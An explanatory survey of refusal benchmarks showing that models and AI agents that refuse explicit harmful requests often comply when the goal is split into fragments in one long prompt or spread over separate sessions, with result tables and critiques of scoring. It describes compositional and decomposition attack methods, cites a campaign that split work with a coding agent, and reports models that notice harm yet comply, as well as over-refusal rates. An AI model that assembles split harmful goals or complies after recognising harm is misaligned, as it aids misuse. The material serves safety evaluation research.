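# How well safety benchmarks measure refusal when harmful intent is split across instructions

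## What does a refusal benchmark test, and how can harmful intent be split?

Companies train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. To measure how well this works, testers use refusal benchmarks, which are standard sets of harmful requests, and record how a model responds. The share of requests that the model declines is its refusal rate. Most of these benchmarks use explicit requests, which state the whole harmful goal in one place. A person can also split the goal into several parts that each look harmless, and a model that scores well on explicit requests may not refuse these.

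Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, describe refusal as something that safety training often instils: the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. A jailbreak is an input made to get around this and obtain content that the model would otherwise refuse to give. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, put the attacker's task as a formula. Given a harmful goal G, find a prompt P such that

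JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True.

LLM(P) is the model's response to the prompt P, and the judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether the response counts as a success for the attacker. The judge compares the response with the goal rather than with the prompt, and P can be any text. This definition of a jailbreak therefore doesn't require the prompt to state the goal, although the prompts used in tests usually do.

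Refusal is also less of a yes-or-no matter than it used to be. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI changed its training to penalise unsafe output in proportion to its severity and reward help that stays within the safety rules. A model trained this way may answer part of a doubtful request and leave out the dangerous part. A tester who only counts refusals would mark that answer as a failure, which is one reason to check the response's content as well. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses one judge for unsafe content and another for refusal on the same responses.

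### The four parts of a refusal benchmark

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) divides a benchmark into a dataset of forbidden prompts and a method for evaluating the responses. To study split intent, it helps to divide it further into a list of goals, a way of delivering them to the model, a judge and a scoring rule. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) makes much the same division. It starts from a set of base prompts and treats a jailbreak as a transformation that turns a base prompt P into a new prompt P′. Asking openly is the special case in which the transformation leaves P unchanged. It is one of many ways to deliver a goal, though it is easy to mistake for the natural one because the datasets store their goals as ready-made requests.

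Judges differ in what they look for. Under the HarmBench criteria an attack succeeds if the model produced the harmful behaviour or clearly tried to, even if the result is faulty; Mazeika and colleagues wanted to keep a model's willingness apart from its skill. Souly and colleagues wanted to know how much an attacker would gain, which takes both. Their judge decides whether the model refused and rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5 and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

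(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A response with ratings of 4 and 3 has rescaled values of 0.75 and 0.5 and scores 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer with the lowest rating on both counts. The same response can therefore be a full success under one benchmark and close to worthless under the other, before anyone has made a mistake (and judges do make mistakes).

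The commonest scoring rule is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = number of goals for which the judge counts the attack as successful ÷ number of goals.

Suppose a list holds 50 goals, the tester collects one response to each, and the judge finds 6 successes. The ASR is 6/50, or 12%. The refusal rate can be lower than 88%, because some responses may be neither successes nor refusals. If the model declined 40 requests and gave useless or off-topic replies to the other 4, the refusal rate is 80%. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the ASR is not a share of responses when a tester tries each goal several times, which is common. With four responses per goal and a rule that one success is enough, 6 successful goals still give an ASR of 12%, whether 6 or 24 of the 200 responses succeeded.

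### Where the standard lists come from

Four harmful-prompt datasets recur throughout this literature. The oldest is AdvBench, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built to test their own automated attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It contains 500 short strings of harmful text, which the attacker must make the model reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviours written as instructions. (Souly and colleagues count 520 prompts in the dataset, all written by a language model.) Later tests reuse the instructions. Zou and colleagues assumed that most safety-trained models decline such requests when asked directly, and their baseline supports this. When they gave 388 of the behaviours to five commercial models without an attack, the attack success rate (ASR) was 8% for GPT-4, 1.8% for GPT-3.5 and zero for the other three.

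By early 2024, papers on automated attacks were hard to compare. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work and proposed HarmBench as a common one. It combines a list of 510 behaviours with a fixed procedure for generating test prompts, collecting responses and judging them. Two hundred are "standard" behaviours, which are self-contained requests modelled on AdvBench and on the dataset of a 2023 competition. Another 100 ask for copyrighted text, and 110 combine a request with an image. The remaining 100 are "contextual" behaviours, in which the request refers to an accompanying passage of background text. The model has to read the two together, somewhat as it would with a split input, but the passage is there to make the task more specific and harder to solve with a search engine, not to keep the goal out of the request.

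The StrongREJECT dataset, which appeared in the same month, has 313 prompts in six categories of harm, with at least 50 in each. Souly and colleagues count 70% of them as new and took another 10% from AdvBench. They chose questions whose answers a person can check, so that a judge can tell a useful response from a vague one.

JailbreakBench, from the spring of 2024, is the smallest of the four, with 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Chao and colleagues wrote 55% of them and took 18% from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and the same 2023 competition. They also wrote 100 benign behaviours, each on the same topic as a harmful one. If a model refuses these too, it is over-refusing, or declining legitimate requests, and its high refusal rate on the harmful behaviours is less meaningful.

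The meaning of a high refusal rate depends partly on how the benchmark's prompts were chosen. Souly and colleagues kept only prompts that the latest models from the major providers already refused, so a newer model's refusal of nearly all of them is weak evidence about how it handles anything harder. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues removed or altered behaviours that many people might want for innocent reasons. This was reasonable, since it is unfair to mark a model down for helping with something that most users ask for legitimately. But the parts of a split goal are requests of this sort. The goals left in the benchmark are harmful on their face, so submitting them as written does not test how a model responds to requests that are harmful only in combination.

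Researchers still use these lists. Nguyen and colleagues (October 2026) compared eight attacks on 50 AdvBench requests. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) uses AdvBench and StrongREJECT to check a method of safety training, and *Safety for Whom?* uses HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Other researchers build new items from the old lists. *MMJailBench* (2026), a test of attacks that are not limited to text, has 272 harmful intents distilled from model providers' policies and earlier benchmarks, including StrongREJECT. *MultiBreak* (2026) criticizes the overlap between benchmarks that expand on the same datasets, and describes existing multi-turn tests as either small extensions of single-turn lists or synthetic sets with limited coverage. A new benchmark may therefore change how harmful goals are delivered without adding many new ones.

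### Three ways to split a goal

In a harmless example, Maya hates surprise parties, and her family has set up the household chatbot to refuse any help with them. Her brother wants to throw her one anyway. If he asks the chatbot to plan a surprise party for Maya, his request is explicit, and the chatbot refuses.

He could instead put everything into one prompt without naming the party. He pastes in several pages of household notes. One entry lists Maya's friends, another mentions a cake for thirty, and a third records that Maya must not be home before seven on Saturday. Then he asks for a timetable for Saturday. No entry reveals the plan, but anyone who reads them together can work it out. A prompt built like this is a compositional attack. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) study the harmful version in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*. They require that no single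 fragment state the complete request and that the fragments together imply a goal equivalent to the original.

Or he could spread the errands over several turns of one conversation, asking about the cake first, then the music, then the wording of the invitations. The messages seem innocent only when read separately. The chatbot can use the earlier turns, so it has the evidence by the end, though perhaps not when it answers about the cake. This also helps the brother, who can read each answer before deciding what to ask next. Fu and colleagues distinguish their design from multi-turn attacks because their attacker submits one prompt and never adapts it.

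In the third arrangement, he opens a new session for every errand, or takes the cake to one chatbot and the music to another, so only he sees the whole plan. The harmful counterpart is a decomposition attack, in which someone carries out a harmful task through separate requests that each look harmless alone. Some authors also use "decomposition" when all the pieces are in one prompt. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) argues that real misuse is often spread over several contexts or sessions, while safety testing typically checks whether a model refuses openly dangerous requests. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents a benchmark for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In this benchmark, the steps can be in separate conversations, and the agent doesn't need to remember earlier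 steps.

These arrangements differ in how much the chatbot can see, which changes what a refusal would mean. With the household notes, it has all the evidence at once, so if it writes the timetable, it has either failed to connect the pieces or connected them and failed to object. With separate sessions, it sees only a person who wants a cake. Most people who want a cake intend no harm, and a chatbot that turned them all away would be over-refusing. A well-behaved model should therefore have a low refusal rate on the separate errands, and the safeguard has to come from elsewhere, such as a provider that looks at one user's requests across sessions. The single conversation falls in between, and the right response may change from turn to turn.

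### The same list, asked openly or in pieces

A dataset such as AdvBench lists goals but does not specify how a tester delivers them. Fu and colleagues prepared four versions of each of the first 100 AdvBench requests. One version placed the full request inside a longer text, and the other three divided its content among fragments. All four ended with the same question. In the shortest setting, fifteen models gave safe responses to an average of 100% of the goals when the text contained the full request, and 60% when the models had to combine two fragments.

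If one laboratory reports an ASR of 2% on AdvBench and another reports 40% for the same model on the same hundred goals, both may have counted correctly, because the first stated the goals openly and the second split them into pieces. Chouldechova and colleagues make the general point that the conditions of an attack are part of the definition of what an ASR estimates. "ASR on AdvBench" is therefore an incomplete description, and it misleads readers who take the low number as a measure of the model's overall safety. Jiang, Chen and Tang (2023) criticized the reliance on openly stated goals within months of AdvBench's release, objecting in *Prompt Packer* that safety work concentrated on harmful prompts with a single intent.

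Kothamasu and colleagues warn that tasks written as single requests may not split cleanly, which limits how freely testers can reuse existing lists. Some pieces may still expose the harmful aim, and others may need wording that no real user would choose, so a score on the pieces could be too high or too low. They therefore wrote 101 seed tasks by hand, each as a chain of dependent steps, and generated their 253 test tasks from those. Fu and colleagues instead kept the AdvBench goals and checked the fragments against their two conditions. This takes less work and allows a direct comparison with the explicit request, but the comparison is valid only to the extent that the fragments add up to the goal they replaced.

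## Do models refuse a harmful goal that they must piece together from one prompt?

Testing whether openly stated goals make a model look safer than it is requires holding the goal fixed and changing only how plainly the prompt reveals it. Fu and colleagues did this with their four versions of each AdvBench request, which differ in how much the model must infer to recognize the goal. All four end with the same neutral question, which only asks the model to combine what the text contains. If safety training has taught a model to object to harmful goals, and not only to harmful wording, its score should hardly change across the versions.

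Models refused much less often when a harmful request was split into fragments. The smallest average drop in the test was from 100% for explicit requests to 60% for requests split into two fragments, on short prompts.

### Four versions of one goal

The surprise party for Maya can stand in for the harmful goals. In the explicit version, one household note contains the brother's whole request. In the two-part version, one note covers the guests and the cake, another covers keeping Maya away until seven, and the chatbot only has to combine them. In the three-part version, the notes refer back to one another, so the chatbot must follow them in order. In the four-part version, the notes lack these links, and the chatbot must work out something that none of them mentions, such as that the party will be at the neighbours' house, before the rest makes sense.

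Each version comes in three lengths. The shortest contains only the notes and the final question. For the other two, Fu and colleagues scattered the same notes at random through text from old books to make prompts of 16,000 and 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With 100 goals, four versions and three lengths, there are 1,200 prompts per model.

A language model wrote the fragments, and a different model checked all 300 sets. No fragment stated the complete request, and in 295 sets the fragments together implied a goal equivalent to the original. Leaving out the other five sets changed the scores of the two rechecked models by at most about two percentage points.

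Neither check requires the fragments to look harmless. In 161 of the 300 sets (54%), the second model found a hint of harm in at least one fragment. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) applies a stricter rule to pairs of questions and images: the question must be harmless by itself and become harmful only together with the image. Many of the sets made from AdvBench might fail a similar rule. But the hints should make a harmful goal easier to notice, so they don't explain why the models did badly.

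A judge, also a language model, compared each response with the original request and scored it from 1 to 5 for how far it fulfilled that request. The measure is the safety ratio (SR):

SR = (1/N) × Σ 1[score(rᵢ) < 5]

N is the number of prompts and rᵢ is the model's response to prompt i. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the score is below 5 and 0 if it is 5. If the judge gives a 5 to 40 of 100 responses, the safety ratio is 60%. This equals 100% minus the attack success rate, where only a score of 5 counts as a success. A vague or muddled answer also counts as safe, so the ratio does not measure refusal alone.

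### How the fifteen models responded

These are the average safety ratios of the 15 models:

| Version | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two parts | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Three parts | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four parts | 52% | 40% | 40% |

Most of the drop comes from splitting the request at all. On the shortest prompts, the drop is 40 points from an explicit request to two parts, and another 8 from two parts to four. The split versions differ in the number of parts and the links between them as well as in the reasoning they require, so Fu and colleagues don't attribute the smaller differences to depth of reasoning alone. The gap between explicit and split requests is much more certain. By resampling the 100 requests 10,000 times, they estimated it at 44 points for the shortest prompts (95% confidence interval 40 to 48)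 and 53 points at 64,000 tokens (49 to 56).

Nine of the models were closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the other six had downloadable weights. In the next table, "split" is the mean of a model's three split scores.

| Model | Explicit, no added text | Split, no added text | Explicit, 64,000 tokens | Split, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 100% | 91% | 98% | 40% |
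| GPT-oss-20b | 100% | 89% | 99% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 85% | 100% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 100% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 75% | 100% | 71% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 100% | 75% | 100% | 54% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 72% | 100% | 61% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100% | 58% | 99% | 45% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 100% | 44% | 100% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 36% | 92% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 35% | 96% | 15% |
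| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 33% | 97% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 27% | 55% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 24% | 91% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 8% | 91% | 22% |

All 15 models score perfectly on the short explicit prompts, but their scores on split versions of the same goals range from 8% to 91%. A benchmark made only of the explicit prompts would give Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-oss-120b the same score, even though they score differently on the split versions. This variation matters more than the average gap for judging whether explicit tests overstate safety, because no single correction would convert a model's explicit score into its split score.

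The effect of prompt length varies by model. The mean split score fell by about 14 points between the shortest and longest prompts, and the two GPT-oss models (OpenAI's models with downloadable weights) accounted for nearly half of the net decline. Qwen3-Next and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher in the long text, possibly because they lost track of some fragments, which counts as safe. At 64,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Flash had a safety ratio of only 55% even when the text contained the full request.

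The fragments' position in the text made little difference to GPT-oss-120b, but the distance between them mattered. In a separate test with contexts of up to 16,000 tokens, its split score averaged 86% when the fragments were adjacent and 68% when they were spread throughout. GPT-oss-20b averaged 74% and 72%, so the effect of distance differed even between two models of the same family.

General ability doesn't predict the scores either. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, was titled *Is Reasoning Capability Enough for Safety in Long-Context Language Models?* and concluded that reasoning capability was not enough. Of the 15 models, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest mathematics rating on LMArena, a public leaderboard, but its split score averaged 35% on short prompts. GPT-oss-20b had one of the lowest ratings but scored 89%. With so few companies in the sample, it's hard to tell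 how much of this reflects how each company trains its models. The problem also affects models that don't reason at length before answering, and two of these, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini, were among the least safe.

### Did the models fail to combine the parts?

A model can get a high safety ratio on the split prompts either by recognising the goal and declining or by failing to connect the fragments and producing something useless. *JailMeter* (2026), which re-evaluated 11 jailbreak methods on 12 models, found that smaller models sometimes look safer because they can't follow complicated instructions well enough to produce the harmful content.

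Fu and colleagues therefore ran a control with harmless goals. They matched each harmful goal with a harmless one from the same subject area, split it in the same way and asked the same final question. Then they measured how often the model worked out the harmless goal. GPT-oss-20b, GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 95% to 100% of cases in every split version, at every length. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b worked out all of the harmless four-part goals, while its safety ratio on the harmful ones was 40%. At the same length, Gemini 3 Flash worked out all of the harmless two-part goals, and its safety ratio on the harmful ones was 2%.

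An unsafe response is already good evidence that a model combined the parts, since it could hardly have fulfilled the whole goal otherwise. The control helps interpret the safe responses. If these three models can nearly always put the fragments together, confusion probably explains few of their safe answers, and the scores reflect at least partly how they treat harm. But this evidence is limited. All the reported accuracies are multiples of five points, which would be a strange coincidence with 100 goals per condition and may mean the sample was smaller. The control also leaves out the Claude and GPT-5 models, whose higher split scores a developer would most want to understand.

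It also doesn't show whether a model that combined the parts noticed that the combined goal was harmful. In a progress report on SoS-VO, a website for security research, the project team describes the problem as "failures of safety judgment after successful composition", but the paper acknowledges that success with harmless goals doesn't directly show how a model processes each harmful one.

Fu and colleagues also examined GPT-oss-20b's written reasoning, sorting its responses at 16,000 tokens by type of failure. When the model reasoned only briefly, its most common failure was combining the parts without identifying the goal as harmful, which happened in 73% of responses. Another 20% included a warning but complied anyway, and 7% were safe. This pattern may not hold for other models or for longer reasoning.

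Other models seem to detect the harmful goal and comply anyway. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models could identify harmful intent when tested on that ability, yet still wrote highly harmful responses. Their reasoning often recognised the harm and then moved on to solving the task. Longer reasoning gives a model more chance to detect a harmful goal, but it may do little for a model that tends to comply even after detecting one.

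### More reasoning, reminders and extra training

Some models have a setting for how much they reason before they answer. Fu and colleagues varied it for GPT-oss-120b without changing anything else about the model. On short prompts, its average split score was 72% at low effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. On 64,000-token prompts, it was 12%, 40% and 63%.

The large improvement shows that the model can do better than it usually does. The February version's headline figure, a fall of more than 50 points in attack success, fits the comparison between low and high effort in the longest text. The medium-effort figures match this model's results in the main test, so raising the effort from its normal level to high improves results by 23 points in long texts and 1 point in short ones, but uses more than twice as much reasoning. Even at high effort, 37% of responses at 64,000 tokens were unsafe.

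GPT-oss-20b improved similarly. At 16,000 tokens, its share of safe responses rose from 7% at low effort to 60% at medium and 76% at high, while the share that failed to identify the harm fell from 73% to 22% and then 13%. The share that warned and complied fell more slowly, from 20% to 18% and then 10%. This roughly fits the idea that extra reasoning mainly helps a model notice the harm, but the reasoning records can't establish this because a larger reasoning budget may also change how a model corrects itself or applies its rules.

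Fu and colleagues got even better results by adding a reminder to consider whether the combined information could be harmful. They put it in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions from whoever deploys the model. Average scores rose from 68% to 97% for GPT-oss-20b, from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1 and from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2. GPT-4.1 doesn't reason at length, so its gain suggests that many of the failures occur because models don't check for combined harm. The scores in the main test also reflect a particular set-up, and a company that deploys the same model with its own safety instructions might see quite different ones.

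The reminder raised over-refusal on 100 sensitive but legitimate questions from 5% to 12% for GPT-oss-20b and from 2% to 13% for GPT-5.2. For GPT-4.1, over-refusal fell from 3% to 2%.

Extra safety training improved results on split requests, but they remained worse than on explicit ones. Fu and colleagues tested a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and two versions that other researchers had trained to be safer, SafePATH and STAR-1. The original had a safety ratio of 72% on explicit requests and 34% on split ones. Both safer versions scored 100% on explicit requests, but on split ones SafePATH scored 82% and STAR-1 only 55%, a difference that testing with explicit requests alone would have missed. Both also refused far more of the harmless questions in XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution. SafePATH refused 41% and STAR-1 36%, compared with 2% for the original.

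A separate filter in front of the model may not make up for the model's weakness in long texts. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 such filters on harmful text and found that they missed more of it as more harmless filler was added. One of them, WildGuard-7B, caught 86% of the harmful inputs at the shortest length and almost none at 32,000 tokens. The share caught by a safety filter from the GPT-oss family dropped only from 84% to 69%. *LongGuard* added filler to harmful text rather than splitting up a harmful goal, so its results don't show how the filters would do on Fu's prompts.

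### How fair is the comparison?

Two of the scoring choices probably make the models look safer than they are. Only a score of 5 counts as unsafe, so a response that includes prohibited content without directly fulfilling the request scores 4 and counts as safe. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) uses the same kind of five-point judging but counts scores of 3 and above as harmful. A lower threshold would reduce the safety ratios, probably more for split requests, because partial answers seem more likely there than when a model recognises a harmful request at once. A response also counts as safe when the model fails to reconstruct the request. Fu and colleagues are right that their rule is conservative in counting responses as unsafe, but for the same reason the safety ratio probably overstates how safe the models are.

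The same rule may overstate the models' safety on explicit requests in long texts. In the harmless control, GPT-oss-20b found and understood the explicitly stated goal in 95% of cases with no added text, but in only 75% at 64,000 tokens. Its 99% safety ratio on explicit harmful requests at that length may therefore include some requests it overlooked. This problem doesn't affect the comparison on short prompts, where the gap is already 44 points, so those results deserve more weight.

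A more serious difficulty is that the explicit and split prompts differ in more than the inference they require. The fragments in a split prompt supply information, and the first version of the paper notes that they may include concrete details absent from the original request. A model that answers a split prompt is therefore partly summarising what the attacker has given it, whereas a model that answers the explicit prompt must supply everything itself. Some of the gap could arise because models are more willing to summarise. A score of 5 also needn't represent much gain for the attacker, who already has most of the information. In terms of the earlier contrast between judges, Fu's test measures willingness more than what the attacker gains.

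Testing the same fragments alongside an open statement of the goal would help to separate these explanations. If models refused that prompt, the summarising wouldn't be the cause. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) uses a similar design for systems that look up documents before answering. It compares no retrieved text, random passages, on-topic passages, and passages that contain the exact answer, so that the effects of harmful content and length can be tested separately.

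The judge seems a smaller worry. Three language models gave identical scores to 96% to 97% of a sample of responses, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.92. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) *Before Retrieval Begins* compared its judge with two others and found lower kappas, 0.70 and 0.77, so high agreement isn't guaranteed with this kind of judging. Judges that agree could also share the same error, and Fu and colleagues say human evaluation would strengthen their results.

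Google's models had some of the lowest scores, and a Gemini model both wrote the fragments and judged the responses. It is unclear whether these facts are connected. When Fu and colleagues had a Qwen model write the fragments instead, the scores changed by an average of 3.4 points, but they ran this comparison only on GPT-oss-20b. The ranking of the companies is therefore less certain than the existence of the gap.

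### Does the result hold for other requests?

The main test uses the first 100 requests in AdvBench, which include near-duplicates. Fu and colleagues extended it to all 520 requests for GPT-oss-20b, GPT-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2. The three models' average split score was 81% with no added text, 57% at 16,000 tokens and 47% at 64,000, while their scores on explicit requests stayed at 97% or above. MiniMax-M2's split score on short prompts was 65% on the full set, compared with 75% on the first 100 requests. Across the original 100 requests and all 15 models, split scores were lower than explicit scores in all seven categories of harm, and average split scores ranged from 33% for cybercrime to 62% for harassment. Some categories are very small, and one has only two requests.

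The gap between explicit and split requests in long texts isn't limited to AdvBench. An appendix reports the same test on the two GPT-oss models with 100 requests from HarmBench. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b had a safety ratio of 92% on explicit requests and 51% to 65% on split ones. GPT-oss-120b scored 91% on explicit requests and 68% to 71% on split ones.

The replication is much less informative for short prompts. With no added text, GPT-oss-20b scored 98% on explicit HarmBench requests and 84% to 92% on split ones, while GPT-oss-120b scored 97% on explicit requests and 92% to 96% on split ones. These gaps are far smaller than the 44-point average in the main test. But the GPT-oss models had the highest split scores of all 15 models on short AdvBench prompts, so a large gap was unlikely. Replicating the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-4.1 would have been a better check of the main result.

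### What is known about newer models

The 15 models date from 2024 and 2025. Their developers have since released newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google. Nobody seems to have published results for these newer models on Fu's prompts, and the evidence from other tests is indirect.

The closest evidence comes from *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), which tried several attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol with 50 AdvBench requests. Both judges gave four older attacks a success rate of 0%, but the paper's own attack, which works in separate stages, sometimes succeeded. One version scored 38% with one judge and 36% with the other. The judges disagreed sharply on a second version, which scored 8% and 50%. The attack differs from Fu's, and it was less effective on this model than on those in the paper's main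 evaluation.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer trajectories. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests made in a single turn, but models can score similarly on such requests and very differently when the harmful intent is split across instructions.

The differences between companies may have persisted. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) searched for universal jailbreaks, defined as those that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and many for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. Google's models also did worse than the newer GPT and Claude models in Fu's test. But searching for universal jailbreaks differs from giving every model the same split prompts, and a model could do well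 on one test and badly on the other.

Anyone who repeats Fu's test on the newer models will also have to establish whether the model or an input filter is refusing the prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 7,664 prompts from public refusal benchmarks. Anthropic's input filter stopped 794 before the model could answer, and the model itself refused 790. A better score on split prompts could therefore mean that the model has learned to recognise the goal, or that the filter reacts to hints in the fragments. Of the 794 filtered prompts, 517 came from sets labelled harmless, so a tester would need to run the harmless split goals through the same system before calling the higher score an improvement.

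## Do AI agents refuse a harmful task when its steps arrive separately?

In Fu and colleagues' test, the model received every fragment of the harmful goal at once. If someone opens a new session for each step, the model receives only one fragment at a time. Suppose Maya's brother does this with an AI agent that can use other software. In one session he has it save a guest list to a shared folder. In the next it orders a cake for that many people, and in a third it books the neighbours' garden. The agent has no memory of the earlier sessions, although the guest list is still in the folder.

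Kothamasu and colleagues tested this with harmful tasks in their benchmark, DecompBench. They gave seven agents 253 tasks, each once as a single request and once as separate steps, and cleared the conversation before every step. Six of the agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the whole tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the split ones. An agent's refusal rate on openly stated tasks is therefore a poor guide to whether it will carry out the same tasks in pieces. Attackers also succeeded more often when they split tasks, but it is harder to tell how much of that increase comes from fewer refusals, because splitting a task may also make it easier to do.

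Kothamasu and colleagues cite a real example of this threat. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers broke their work with the coding agent Claude Code into phases and spread it over many interactions.

### Tasks designed to be divided

DecompBench has four criteria for its tasks:

- Inherent maliciousness: the whole task is harmful in itself.
- Inherent decomposability: the task needs a sequence of dependent steps, and no single action completes it.
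- Benign subtask isolation: no step is a harmful instruction by itself, but completing all the steps achieves the original task.
- Execution difficulty: the whole task is too hard for a weak model that has no safety training.

The last criterion is there because an attacker who could finish the job with a weak, unguarded model would have no reason to split it up for a guarded one. (Tests of misuse uplift measure that advantage directly.)

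Many single-request tasks from older benchmarks can't meet these criteria. If the forbidden task is playing "Happy Birthday" to Maya, it is a single action, and any division would be artificial. Planning her party divides naturally, since the cake depends on the guest list and the invitations depend on the venue. To get tasks that divide naturally, Kothamasu and colleagues drew each seed task as a graph whose arrows show which steps depend on the results of others. They then filled in the graphs from a catalogue of 335 ordinary software actions, such as querying a database or posting a message. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected implausible combinations, GPT-4o wrote the rest as requests, and the researchers checked every task by hand.

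The finished tasks use an average of 2.6 services, such as databases, file storage and chat. They cover eight categories of harm, but audit tampering and financial crime together make up 46.6% of the tasks.

GPT-4o divided each finished task into three to nine steps, with an average of six, and the agents received these steps rather than ones taken from the graphs. GPT-4o saw only the task and a description of the software environment, much as an attacker would. Even a task built to be divisible may produce a step that looks harmful on its own, so Kothamasu and colleagues showed all 1,522 steps, one at a time, to three safety filters. On average the filters labelled 96.5% to 97.3% of the steps harmless, and a human checker agreed with each filter on at least 94% of a sample of 150. That leaves about 40 to 50 steps. If each belongs to a different task, up to a fifth of the tasks contain a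 step that a filter would flag, and agents may have refused some split tasks because of those steps.

### How the seven agents responded

All seven models ran in OpenHands, an open-source framework that lets models use tools. Kothamasu and colleagues reset the software environment before each task. Within a split task, the files and database entries from earlier steps stayed in place and were the agent's only record of what it had done.

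Each task has about four checkpoints, which are yes-or-no conditions that a successful attack must meet, such as a new row in a database. The ASR here counts an attack as successful only if every checkpoint passes. A refusal means the agent explicitly declined the whole task or, in the split version, at least one of its steps. In the table, an execution failure is a task the agent neither refused nor completed.

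| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Full success, whole | Full success, split | Execution failure, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% | 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% | 26.1% |
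| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% | 66.1% |

For the first six agents, the full success rate rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. The rate for Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small coding model with downloadable weights, only roughly doubled, because it already refused fewer than a quarter of the tasks when given them whole.

Agents refused far fewer tasks when the steps arrived separately, even though they had about six chances to refuse a split task and only one to refuse a whole task. Refusals fell for every agent in all eight categories of harm. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the newest models tested from their companies, refused more of the split tasks than the older ones did, but still no more than one in six.

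Kothamasu and colleagues conclude that current safeguards fail to reason reliably about intent that builds up over several steps. But their test gave the agents little chance to do so, because agents that could no longer see the earlier conversation could only infer the plan from what earlier steps had left in the environment. The results show that model refusal doesn't protect against this kind of misuse, but they are weaker evidence about the model's judgement.

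Letting the agent remember earlier requests would test its judgement better. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) did this with 199 tasks that lead a coding agent to introduce a security flaw through three ordinary-looking work requests. A program then tests whether the flaw can be exploited, so no model has to judge the result. With a new session for each request, nine agents produced the flaw in 53.3% to 85.9% of tasks and refused only twice in nearly 1,800 attempts. With one continuous session, the share of tasks in which the agent produced the flaw fell by 22.6 percentage points for GPT-5.3, 15.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 for GPT-5.4. It hardly changed for the Gemini and Kimi agents.

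When Steinberg and Gal instead asked the four Claude and GPT agents openly for the same flaws, success rates were between 0% and 20.4%. They attribute about half of the gap between open and split requests to lost memory, but the share calculated from their figures for these four agents is much smaller, from about 4% for GPT-5.4 to 35% for GPT-5.3. Most of the gap would therefore remain even if an agent could see all its earlier work. However, the tasks were unusually hard to recognize as harmful. Only about half of the candidates were selected, based partly on whether AI code reviewers let the finished code pass.

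### A failed attack is not a refusal

Claude Opus 5 completed 108 of the 253 split tasks, an attack success rate of 42.7%. It refused 37 and neither refused nor finished the other 108. The attack success rate doesn't separate these last two outcomes, so it doesn't show that the model refused only about a quarter of the 145 tasks it didn't complete.

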